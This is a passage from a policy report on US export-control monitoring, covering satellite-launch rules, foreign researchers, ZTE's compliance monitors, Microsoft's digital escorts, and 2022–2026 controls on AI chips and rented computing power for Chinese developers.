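European manufacturers that want to launch satellites on Chinese rockets still have one reason to leave out American parts, whichever department controls those parts. In 2012 the departments proposed requiring an American licence for any European satellite going to China that contained even one American connector designed for satellites, and said officials should normally refuse the licence.

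### New rules from 2024 to 2026

On 23 October 2024 the two departments published four rules on space exports, only two of which changed the law at once. Akin Gump's *First Significant Changes in Over a Decade to US Export Controls* (2024), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the differences:

- A final Commerce rule removed licence requirements for certain spacecraft and related items going to Australia, Canada and Britain.
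- An interim Commerce rule, also in force immediately, removed them for certain spacecraft parts going to more than 30 allied countries and loosened controls on over 70 kinds of part.
- A proposed State rule would redraw the rocket and satellite categories of the Munitions List and exempt some work for space agencies, space tourism and research.
- A proposed Commerce rule would make matching changes to its own list.

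The two rules in force mostly help trade with countries whose launches were already exempt from compulsory monitoring. The State Department's proposed exemption for space agency programmes would also exclude the old problem cases, commercial communications satellites launched from Russia, Ukraine or Kazakhstan.

Nearly two years later the State proposal was still pending. Sean Wilson, a former White House space official, argues in CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* that the proposal set arbitrary limits on technology that foreign firms already sell. On 20 August 2026 the White House issued a new space transportation policy, which gives State and Commerce until 18 December to update their export controls as appropriate. Wilson writes that for decades Washington often refused to export rocket technology even to close allies and did not encourage new rocket programmes abroad, but that the new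 policy promotes such exports to allies and partners. Monitors were there largely to stop Americans from improving foreign rockets, so they have less to prevent where the government now approves of that help.

Diplomatic decisions can also change who needs a monitor. In September 2026 the State Department added Saudi Arabia and Peru to its list of major non-NATO allies, according to Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR*. Under the 1998 law, launches in those countries or by their nationals should now be exempt from compulsory monitoring, though neither country has an established satellite launch business.

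The State Department also spent 90 days rewriting its arms export rules. By the time this effort ended on 28 October, it had advanced 12 regulatory actions, including a general licence for trusted governments and a 50-day target for decisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews*. Launching a satellite is not in itself an export, and Legal 500's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Omnibus Amendments Proposed Rule* (2026) explains that one proposal would apply this exclusion only to items launched into orbit or beyond. Public comments closed on 30 November.

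### American rockets on foreign soil

Washington has also had to protect its technology when American rockets fly from other countries, which it does through technology safeguards agreements with the host governments. New Zealand signed one in 2016, Brazil in 2019, Australia in 2023 and Norway in 2025. New Zealand's agreement supports launches by Rocket Lab, an American company with a launch site on the country's Mahia peninsula.

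These agreements use several of the physical safeguards that China accepted in 1988. Americans control who enters the areas holding their equipment, and the host must return debris after an accident. The arrangement can be politically awkward. Brazil signed an earlier agreement in 2000, but its Congress never approved it, and critics objected to American control of areas on Brazilian soil.

Protecting an American rocket abroad is easier in one respect. If the satellite is also American, Americans can have most of the discussions about fitting the two together among themselves. The host needs to know about safety, weather and the launch schedule, but has little reason to ask how the rocket works. Fences, escorts and locked rooms can therefore replace much of the monitoring that meetings would otherwise require.

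All four host countries are allies whose launches are exempt from compulsory monitoring, which makes the safeguards agreements more important. Boucher (2026), however, reports in *U.S. space transportation policy leaves Canada's export status open* that the August policy leaves Canada's export-control status unresolved until mid-December.

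## 1981–2025: Monitoring visiting scholars, foreign employees and remote engineers

Since the early 1980s, the US government has tried to control the daily contact that visiting scholars and foreign engineers have with their colleagues mainly by setting conditions and leaving the host to apply them. A satellite company can ask for a monitor weeks before each technical meeting, but a scholar who spends three months in a laboratory, or a foreign engineer who works there, talks to colleagues all day.

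### Universities refuse to watch their visitors

In September 1981 a State Department officer wrote to a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota about Qi Yulu, a Chinese scholar in his department. Officials feared that Qi would learn about software with military uses. The officer suggested that Qi take courses, do little applied research, and not see source code or unpublished government-funded work. He also asked to be told before Qi visited any industrial or research facility.

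The university's president, C. Peter Magrath, replied that unpublished government-funded research was going on all over the campus. He said that to comply with the request about visits, he would have to confine Qi to the student union or contact Washington several times a day. The officer answered that Magrath had misunderstood him, but the president still refused to have faculty report on their students. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reprints these letters, along with one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) about the Soviet scientist Mikhail Gololobov. The State Department wanted MIT to keep him away from nutritional research, genetic engineering and anything the Pentagon paid for. MIT's provost wrote that the university could "neither accept nor enforce" such restrictions.

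Newspapers reported a similar case in January 1982. Nikolai Umnov, a Soviet specialist in how robots move, was due to spend three months at American universities under an exchange programme. According to AP's *Universities Rebuff State Department Restrictions on Soviet Visitor* (1982), the State Department wanted him to see only published work and to keep to the mechanical theory of robot locomotion. It did not want him to visit companies or learn about control units and programming techniques. Stanford's vice-provost, Gerald Lieberman, replied that the campus was open to thousands of visiting scholars a year. Even if Stanford had the means to "monitor or police" them, he wrote, doing so would disrupt its research.

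Stanford dropped off Umnov's itinerary, and the University of Wisconsin planned to withdraw too. At Ohio State, where Umnov was to spend six weeks, Professor Robert McGhee said he would accept the restrictions for a visit of two or three days but no longer. A host can accompany a guest for three days, but doing so is impractical over six weeks, when the guest becomes almost a member of the laboratory.

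Some Stanford faculty thought the university was exaggerating. The *Faculty Statement on Soviet Visitors* (1982) called Stanford's position "overly rigid". John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in notes filed with the AP story that the office for foreign visitors could leave sensitive projects off Umnov's schedule and tell the researchers it had done so. He admitted that this would not stop someone from telling Umnov everything in a coffee shop, but thought it would probably achieve most of what the State Department wanted. McCarthy was probably right that a university can keep a visitor out of a room, but Lieberman's objection applies better to conversations, which a university can't control through a visitor's schedule.

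In February the State Department relaxed its terms. Umnov could now see any research intended for publication or academic presentation, though he still could not visit companies. *State Dept.'s Restrictions Hinder Visit by Scientist* (Senger) quotes a spokesman for the National Academy of Sciences, which was arranging the visit, as saying that the first version had included terms one "couldn't enforce". Stanford accepted the new terms and planned to treat Umnov like any other foreign visitor. But that September, *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* (Ackland and Atlas, 1982) reported that the State Department had then refused him a visa. The government could enforce a visa refusal without the university's help.

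### The Corson report and NSDD-189

The government was also restricting what American scientists could say in front of foreigners. In August 1982 the Pentagon had more than 90 of about 500 papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego that four Russians were attending, although none of the papers was classified.

The National Academies had meanwhile asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. The panel found that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, but that universities and open scientific communication had supplied "very little" of it. Some Soviet exchange visitors had intelligence assignments and had strayed well beyond their agreed fields. The panel was especially concerned about the know-how that visitors gain by working on a research project for an extended period. Bucy's task force had likewise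 ranked continuing contact among the most effective ways to transfer technology.

The National Academies panel nevertheless rejected monitoring, partly because universities lacked the means to track the movement of people or information. It recommended leaving research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

- it is developing quickly, and basic science soon leads to applications;
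- it has direct military uses, or has both civil and military uses and involves production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

If research met all four criteria but did not warrant classification, the government could bar citizens of certain countries from working on a project it funded, and could take 60 days to review a manuscript and ask for changes. It could ask a university to report any of these citizens who tried to join, if the university happened to learn of them, but not to keep them under surveillance. The panel in effect chose a narrow ban that a university could apply when assigning people to projects.

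President Reagan's directive of September 1985, NSDD-189, went further towards openness. Its full title is *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), and it defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. These results were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the funding agency had to classify it, and had to consider classification before awarding the grant.

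Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone in a debate it traced to the Bucy report. The Los Angeles Times (2000) wrote that without Reagan's order, professors would have had to police visiting scientists. But the directive allowed other restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned of a loophole in it.

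Export control laws are such statutes, and the Commerce Department held that they covered know-how for using controlled equipment, even in fundamental research. Its rules defined "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Almost nobody in a laboratory would need a licence if the rule applied only to foreign researchers who had to learn all six, but a great many might if learning one was enough.

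The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004) recommended changing the definition, because one person rarely performs all six activities. It also recommended basing licensing on a person's country of birth as well as current citizenship or residence. Two university associations expressed "grave concern" about these recommendations in COGR's *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004). In 2006 Commerce decided that the definition required all six activities. Even so, Commerce officials later led the National Institutes of Health to think that its foreign researchers needed licences. The institutes filed 37 applications over 17 months before a Commerce official told them to stop because their research was exempt.

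### Conditions on foreign employees

Companies doing proprietary research don't have this exemption, so they may need a deemed export licence before their foreign engineers can work with controlled technology in the United States. GAO found that Commerce approved 822 of these licences and rejected three in fiscal year 2001. Chinese citizens accounted for 73 per cent of the approvals, and most licences involved electronics, computers or telecommunications.

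Officials could approve nearly all applications because they attached conditions to almost every licence. Standard conditions barred the employee from using powerful computers without monitoring, from helping to design computers above a certain performance level, and from seeing technical data on advanced microprocessors or some chipmaking equipment. The employer had to write security procedures and send Commerce a copy. Pentagon officials told the auditors that they would have opposed many of the applications without the conditions.

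Many licences also stated that Commerce would monitor the employer's compliance with the conditions. The Pentagon and the State Department assumed that it was doing so.

### Whether anyone checked the conditions

GAO's auditors spoke to agents in all eight of Commerce's enforcement field offices and to officials at 11 companies with deemed export licences. Both groups said that Commerce rarely visited companies to check compliance. Headquarters checked whether companies had sent in their security procedures, and telephoned those that had not. Over the previous five years, Commerce had scheduled more than 3,500 visits abroad to check on exported goods, almost 900 of them in China.

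Commerce officials explained that other work, such as counterterrorism, had priority, and that the licensing system assumed companies were honest. They also said their enforcement staff could not check compliance with some licence conditions. Staff could not tell whether the features on a chip were smaller than the licence allowed, or verify what a foreign employee had discussed with colleagues. More money could have paid for engineers who understood chips, but it would not have helped an inspector on an annual visit find out what employees had said months earlier.

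GAO recommended a programme of risk-based checks, and new conditions wherever the existing ones were unenforceable. Commerce agreed that it needed more realistic conditions but insisted that its monitoring was effective. Two years later its Office of Inspector General found that Commerce still made no on-site inspections of licence holders because it lacked the resources. Companies could therefore keep receiving new licences whether or not they had complied with the old ones. Deemed exports, the licences affected, made up about 846 of the 12,446 applications that Commerce processed in fiscal year 2003, or roughly one in 15.

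Commerce started a monitoring programme in fiscal year 2006 but dropped it after 2007, citing its budget and competing priorities. When GAO examined the subject again in 2011, it found that Commerce was also screening far fewer visa applications for signs that someone might gain access to controlled technology without a licence. In 2001 Commerce had screened about 54,000 applications and referred 160 cases to its field offices. In 2009 it screened 150 and referred one. Officials said that following up leads produced better investigations, but gave GAO no documents to support this.

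From 2004 to 2009, Commerce fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million, or roughly $160,000 each on average, for giving foreign nationals unauthorised access to technology. These cases prove that violations happened but are weak evidence of how common they were. GAO tried to gauge the risk by comparing visas with licences. The United States had approved about 1.05 million skilled-work visas in technical fields for citizens of 13 countries of concern, while deemed export licences covered 3,178 people from the same countries.

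The comparison between visas and licences is weak, because most people with such visas never work with controlled technology and some who do are exempt. The proportions also varied enormously between countries. For one country there were about 818,000 visas and 444 people under licence, and for another about 149,000 visas and 2,184 people under licence. GAO presented the visa holders as a group that Commerce should examine, for example by sampling. The auditors also interviewed 33 companies, universities and other organisations, but did not choose them at random. None of the audits could show how often licence holders broke their conditions, because nobody had collected that information.

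### The chip rules of 2022

When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China in October 2022, officials left certain deemed exports out of the new licence requirements. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General warned a year later that American companies could therefore reveal the restricted technology to Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the audit that followed, *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, officials thought that licensing might damage American companies' lead in technology and that companies already had a strong incentive to guard their secrets.

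A company has reason to guard what is valuable to its business, such as chip designs that an employee could take to a competitor, but this may not be what matters to a foreign army. Commerce enforcement officials had also told GAO before its 2011 report that many small and medium-sized employers had no means of protecting sensitive technology. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) concluded that BIS had not minimised the risk of unauthorised releases to China, though it did not object to the exclusion itself.

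BIS has struggled to keep up with checks even on goods, which an inspector can count. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covered checks on items already shipped to China and Hong Kong. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 of about 9.35 million exports for such checks, or roughly one in 15,000. The auditors found that 99 of the checks were still open in BIS's records, including 23 that nobody had carried out. BIS managers learnt of this only from the audit.

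### The monitors at ZTE

The government can also put monitors inside a company that has broken the rules. In March 2017 the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer ZTE pleaded guilty to illegally sending American equipment to Iran, and a federal judge in Texas appointed a monitor for its probation. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible. It banned American companies from supplying ZTE, which soon had to stop its main operations.

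A new settlement that June allowed ZTE to resume business. ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board and senior managers. It also had to pay for a team of compliance coordinators for ten years. Commerce chose the coordinators, who report to the department, and described their job as monitoring ZTE's compliance in real time. In August 2018 Commerce named Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor, to lead them. Their monitoring covers ZTE and its subsidiaries worldwide.

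The coordinators cannot punish ZTE, but if they report a serious violation, Commerce can restore the ban and can also claim the $400 million. The Pentagon's launch monitors in the 1990s had no such intermediate penalty behind them. The work at ZTE is also better suited to monitoring. The coordinators mainly need to find out whether ZTE is sending products with American parts or software to forbidden customers, and these sales leave orders, invoices and shipping records. A team that stays for years can compare these records and question the staff who made them, without having to be present when engineers talk.

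Little of what the coordinators have found is public. Commerce did not restore the ban in the first seven years of the settlement. ZTE may have complied, but the team may also have missed violations, or Commerce may have tolerated them. The judge in Texas extended his own monitor's term to 2022, and in March of that year he found that ZTE had violated its probation. Chinese researchers had entered the country on visas for visiting scholars at Georgia Tech but worked for ZTE in New Jersey. Prosecutors in Georgia had charged a former ZTE research director over the scheme a year earlier. The judge ended the probation without a further penalty.

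### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud computing systems for the Pentagon. The Pentagon required people who handled its sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft had Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, act as intermediaries between the foreign engineers and the systems.

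An engineer in China would describe a task, such as updating a firewall or fixing a bug. An escort accepted the job and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer then sent the commands, and the escort copied them into the Pentagon's system.

In principle, this gave escorts tighter control than any launch monitor had, because the escort was present for the whole task and no command took effect until the escort entered it. But many escorts were former military personnel with little programming experience, in jobs that paid not much more than the minimum wage. One told ProPublica that escorts trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious but could not really tell. An escort who could not read the commands would enter them anyway, and a former Microsoft engineer explained that a file of commands whose name suggested a routine server repair might do something quite different.

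Microsoft replied that its staff and contractors followed the government's requirements and that engineers abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems. It said that escorts received training, that an internal review process provided a further check, and that it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft gave the Pentagon in 2025 mentioned escorts but not engineers in China. ProPublica did not report any case of an engineer abusing the system.

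The digital escorts were a security arrangement, not a condition of an export licence. The main fear was that someone in China might steal data or sabotage a system, whereas an export monitor is meant to stop Americans from teaching foreigners too much. But both arrangements work only if the observer understands what is happening, and it was already doubtful in the 1990s that some launch monitors did. The escorts show that this problem can persist even when the observer carries out every action.

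Microsoft announced within days that engineers in China would no longer support the Pentagon's cloud systems. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Pentagon which other contractors used Chinese staff and how they trained their escorts. In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, ordered an outside audit of the programme at Microsoft's expense, and told other software suppliers to end any Chinese involvement in their work on Pentagon systems.

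The Pentagon then banned cloud companies from using staff from adversary countries on its systems, but still let other foreigners work under escort. Escorts now need technical expertise in the systems they oversee, and companies must keep detailed logs of the commands escorts run for foreign engineers. In December 2025 Congress used the annual defence authorisation act to prohibit people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from having direct or indirect access to the Pentagon's cloud systems.

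## 2022–2026: Engineering help and rented computing power for foreign AI developers

Microsoft's escorts entered commands on behalf of foreign engineers who maintained American computers. A foreign company can train an AI model without an escort by renting chips in someone else's data centre, sending its data and programs over the network, and downloading the finished model. No chip crosses a border, and nobody at the data centre has to explain anything to the customer.

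In October 2022, BIS started requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. A year later it extended the controls to weaker chips and many more countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. Chinese companies could no longer lawfully buy the best chips, but no rule clearly stopped them from renting access to them. The rules also barely covered American engineers who helped Chinese developers get more out of chips they already owned.

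### Why renting was not an export

BIS had long advised that supplying computing power was not an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes this reasoning.

The position rests on three advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises. In 2009 BIS advised that if a customer creates controlled technology on rented computers and sends it abroad, the customer, not the provider, is the exporter. In 2011 it added that the provider needs no deemed export licences for foreign staff who can see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it advised that using software over a network without downloading it does not export the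 software. Each opinion dealt with particular facts, and BIS wrote all of them years before anyone trained a large AI model on rented chips.

The reasoning holds up well if the aim is to protect know-how, since a customer who rents a chip learns almost nothing about how to make one. But the chip controls also aimed to limit what Chinese developers could do with the chips, and developers can do nearly as much with rented chips as with their own. The main difference is that a provider can cut off a customer's access. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that cloud companies already meter their customers' use for billing. In principle, this makes rented computing power easier to trace than exported chips.

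### Limits on American help, and a proposal to identify customers

The October 2022 rules also restricted "US persons", which include American citizens, permanent residents and companies. They now needed a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China, even if they supplied no American goods. This was the closest Commerce had come to the State Department's control on defense services, but it concerned making chips. An American could generally still help a Chinese company use its chips, unless the help involved controlled technology or the American knew it would serve certain military purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction.

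In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, but no one would have needed permission for a training run.

Commerce appears never to have put these duties into force. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training-run reporting, though an order from his first term still supported the customer checks. A year later Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat, complained in the House that there were no clear or consistent safeguards against remote access to American chips, as recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In June 2026 two members introduced a Cloud Security Act, which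 would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The members would have had less reason to propose it if companies already had to report large training runs.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration issued a far more ambitious rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, though companies from 18 favoured countries could mostly rely on an exemption. China and other embargoed countries remained almost entirely shut out, and the rest of the world faced national quotas. Data centre operators could obtain a general authorisation if they accepted conditions on security and access. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced AI models, which are the numbers produced by training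 and needed to run the model.

The rule required companies to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

The older chip controls stayed in force, and officials were already using them to restrict renting. According to an analysis on Mondaq, licences for chips going to the Middle East usually barred companies from China and other embargoed countries from physical or virtual access. Such a condition works like a proviso in a satellite licence. BIS had said that it did not regulate the rental service, but it could refuse to let the chips be exported unless the buyer accepted limits on renting. It does not have this option if the chips stay in the United States. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted thought access limits "quite doable" for data centres abroad, but legally harder for those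 on American soil.

### What the May 2025 guidance covered

On the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS also explained when existing law might apply to training AI models for companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A licence might be necessary for:

- exporting chips to a data centre company that will use them for such training;
- transferring chips that a data centre company already has, for the same purpose;
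- any "support" that an American gives to such training.

The last item covers engineering help directly, even if no hardware changes hands. But all three apply only if the supplier or helper knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The Mondaq analysis concludes that training a model for a Chinese company was a warning sign that obliged the supplier to ask more questions, not a violation in itself. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) summarises the same guidance but omits the knowledge condition, so it seems to cover training for Chinese companies in general. A compliance officer who read both summaries might have been unsure whether to refuse a Chinese customer or only ask it more questions.

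BIS also warned foreign companies that training such models could put them on the Entity List, which generally bars those on it from receiving American technology without a licence.

A satellite engineer can decide whether to answer a question by checking it against the licence. Under the May 2025 guidance, the decision to help an AI developer depends on how the model will be used, perhaps years later. Even the developer may not know that, especially if it releases the weights for anyone to download.

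### Conditions on H200 sales to China

In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips. The H200 is a generation behind its Blackwell chips, but by one estimate it is six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best Nvidia chip that China could lawfully buy.

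Some of the conditions protect American buyers. Applicants must certify that sales to China will not materially delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers, and that total shipments to China will not exceed half of those to users in the United States. The chips must also pass through an American testing laboratory, which allows the government to collect a 25 per cent tariff.

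The seller must also identify the users of the chips, restrict resale, disclose prospective remote users and prevent unauthorised remote access. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit compliance once the chips are in China, where buyers can move them or hide behind shell companies.

Nvidia also has the conflict of interest that Bucy's task force saw in companies that sold computers to the Soviet bloc. It has less access to the machines than those companies had, because they kept staff on site.

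The conditions have had little testing. By 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. Suppliers had not yet delivered any of these chips, and Nvidia later said it had stopped selling H200s to China. Beijing had also been discouraging the purchases, and reportedly made some import approvals conditional on buying Chinese chips as well.

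### The Remote Access Security Act

Several members of Congress thought BIS needed a new law to control the renting of computing power directly. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

The House bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access, from a different location, to an item under American export jurisdiction "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service". The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, and it covers negligent as well as deliberate access. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS may regulate. It would not itself prohibit anything,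 and BIS would have to decide which items, users and purposes required a licence.

The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced with two colleagues, is considerably narrower.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
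| Items | Everything under US export jurisdiction | Items on Commerce's control list |
| Type of service | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure |
| Risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Time limit | None | Ten years |

Some House members may not have noticed how broad their bill was. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the chamber that it covered access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which describes the Senate bill better than the House bill. The Senate bill's wording on risk, by contrast, may be too narrow. If BIS must show that use of an item has already demonstrated a serious risk, it may have to wait until someone has trained a dangerous model.

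The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) found another gap in the Senate bill. According to its brief, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the bill covers a customer who rents bare machines but not one who trains the same model on a managed platform, where the provider runs more of the software. IAPS recommends including such platforms.

The House version goes further and appears to cover finished software that customers use online, including AI models. Commerce has already tried to control access to models without the new law. It told the AI company Anthropic in a letter that exporting two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals required a licence. Anthropic shut off access, although IAPS was unsure whether existing law covered people who used the models online and never received the weights.

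Neither bill has become law on its own, but Congress may pass a version of them as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act, with language backed by McCormick to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Scott's approval was the last the measure needed before going into the package, which both chambers still have to pass. BIS had already issued a rule on remote access in November under its existing powers.

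### Nvidia's help for DeepSeek

Engineering advice can have a similar effect to renting more computing power. If engineers show a company how to train the same model with 20 per cent fewer chip-hours, its existing chips can do work that would previously have required 25 per cent more chips.

On 28 January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to the Commerce Secretary about Nvidia's work with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. A year earlier, DeepSeek had surprised Washington with models that rivalled leading American ones but had needed much less computing power. The committee had obtained Nvidia records covering 2024. According to the letter, they show that Nvidia's technology development staff helped DeepSeek train more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". In an internal report, Nvidia boasted that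 the full training of DeepSeek-V3 took only 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which would be about 58 days with 2,000 chips.

The quotations are weaker evidence of Nvidia's role than they look, because DeepSeek used nearly identical words, and the same figure, to describe its own work in its December 2024 technical report on V3. Nvidia's staff may have been passing on a customer's success story. The letter also refers to extensive technical support, but it does not describe any specific advice or estimate how many chip-hours Nvidia's help saved. The records may document that support in detail.

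Nvidia replied, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, that China had more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications and that it made no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. The reply did not address the advice either.

The help appears to have been lawful. Nvidia had designed the H800 for the Chinese market and sold it there until BIS restricted its export in 2023. DeepSeek was not on any American blacklist. Moolenaar himself wrote that nothing in the public record marked it as a military contractor, and that Nvidia had treated it as a legitimate commercial partner entitled to standard technical support. His committee had separately accused DeepSeek of using chips that the United States bars China from buying. Knowingly servicing illegally exported chips would be an offence, but Moolenaar does not accuse Nvidia of that in the letter.

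The case resembles the launch-failure investigations of the 1990s in several ways. American engineers helped a Chinese organisation get better results from equipment it already had, and their employer had a commercial interest in its success. No government monitor attended, and Congress learnt of the work later from company documents. The know-how may also be reusable, since a way of spreading calculations efficiently across thousands of chips can help with the next model, much as a method for diagnosing failures can help with the next rocket. Bucy's task force had wanted to control products that came with sophisticated operating or application know-how, and Nvidia's chips, with the support it provided for them, fit that description.

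Hughes and Loral needed a State Department licence for their advice and did not have one. Nvidia had no comparable licence to seek, because Commerce's rules had no general equivalent of a defense service.

Know-how also flowed differently in the two cases. China's rocket engineers had reached the wrong diagnosis, and the Americans could see why. DeepSeek's engineers were already very capable, and Nvidia said one purpose of the relationship was to improve its own products, so it presumably expected to learn from them too. DeepSeek then published many of its methods and released its models for anyone to use, whereas China had strong reasons to keep its rocket improvements secret.

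The military connection is also looser than it was for satellite launches, where the Long March boosters had served as missiles too. The letter cites reports that Chinese military hospitals and mobilisation offices use DeepSeek's models, and that the armed forces are testing them for command and intelligence work. These uses may become important, but most need a good general-purpose model, which the Chinese military could get from other developers.

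Moolenaar concluded that nobody can separate civilian from military customers in China, because Chinese law requires every company to cooperate with state intelligence. He asked for strict enforcement of the H200 conditions even if that ended the sales. William Reinsch had given senators similar advice about satellite launches in 2000. Monitoring would have been hard to apply in the DeepSeek case, because officials in 2024 had no publicly known reason to send a monitor to a civilian customer's meetings.

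### Renting in Southeast Asia

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* attributes this largely to data centres that served Chinese customers, though some of the chips were probably smuggled to China. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would increase China's supply of advanced computing power by about 60 per cent.

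Most companies involved seem to have thought such rentals were lawful. In October 2023 BIS required a licence to send advanced chips to another country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this included chips the entity only rented. In November 2026 it stated that the requirement already applied if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It also advised companies that had broken the rule to report themselves. The National Law Review treats this as a retroactive ban, because BIS had given little sign before then that it read the rule that way.

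The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business. Its assets rose about 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to an AP report carried by WSVN. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* relays a New York Times investigation which found that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia's chips. The Times reported allegations that Megaspeed had made the chips available to Chinese companies or sent them on to China. Megaspeed says there is no evidence of such exports.

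The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, according to a US government statement reported in The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026).

*Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, gives the government's account. Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. On 24 June, BIS carried out a post-shipment check at Megaspeed with the company's consent and with its chief executive, Alice Huang, present. Singapore's officials learnt only then that the Americans were interested in the company. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the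 police wanted to know whether they had gone anywhere else.

To find out, the police needed records from other countries. They asked for help with Supermicro, an American server supplier, but say they received little from the company or the American authorities. In February 2026 they concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information and barred her from returning. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

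In October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Jensen Huang admitted an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. China denies trying to ensnare him, and Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, about two years after it began investigating.

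Malaysia's trade ministry says Megaspeed's affiliate there, Speedmatrix, imports its own servers and chips and runs them in rented data centres. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, reports that officials have visited these sites as part of their regular monitoring but deny having cleared the company. An inspector can count the servers and compare their serial numbers with the shipping papers. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to do a similar count of its chips. A full count would be good evidence against smuggling, but it would not show whether the chips had been used to train models for a Chinese customer.

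## 2023–2026: What a compute provider can observe of a training run

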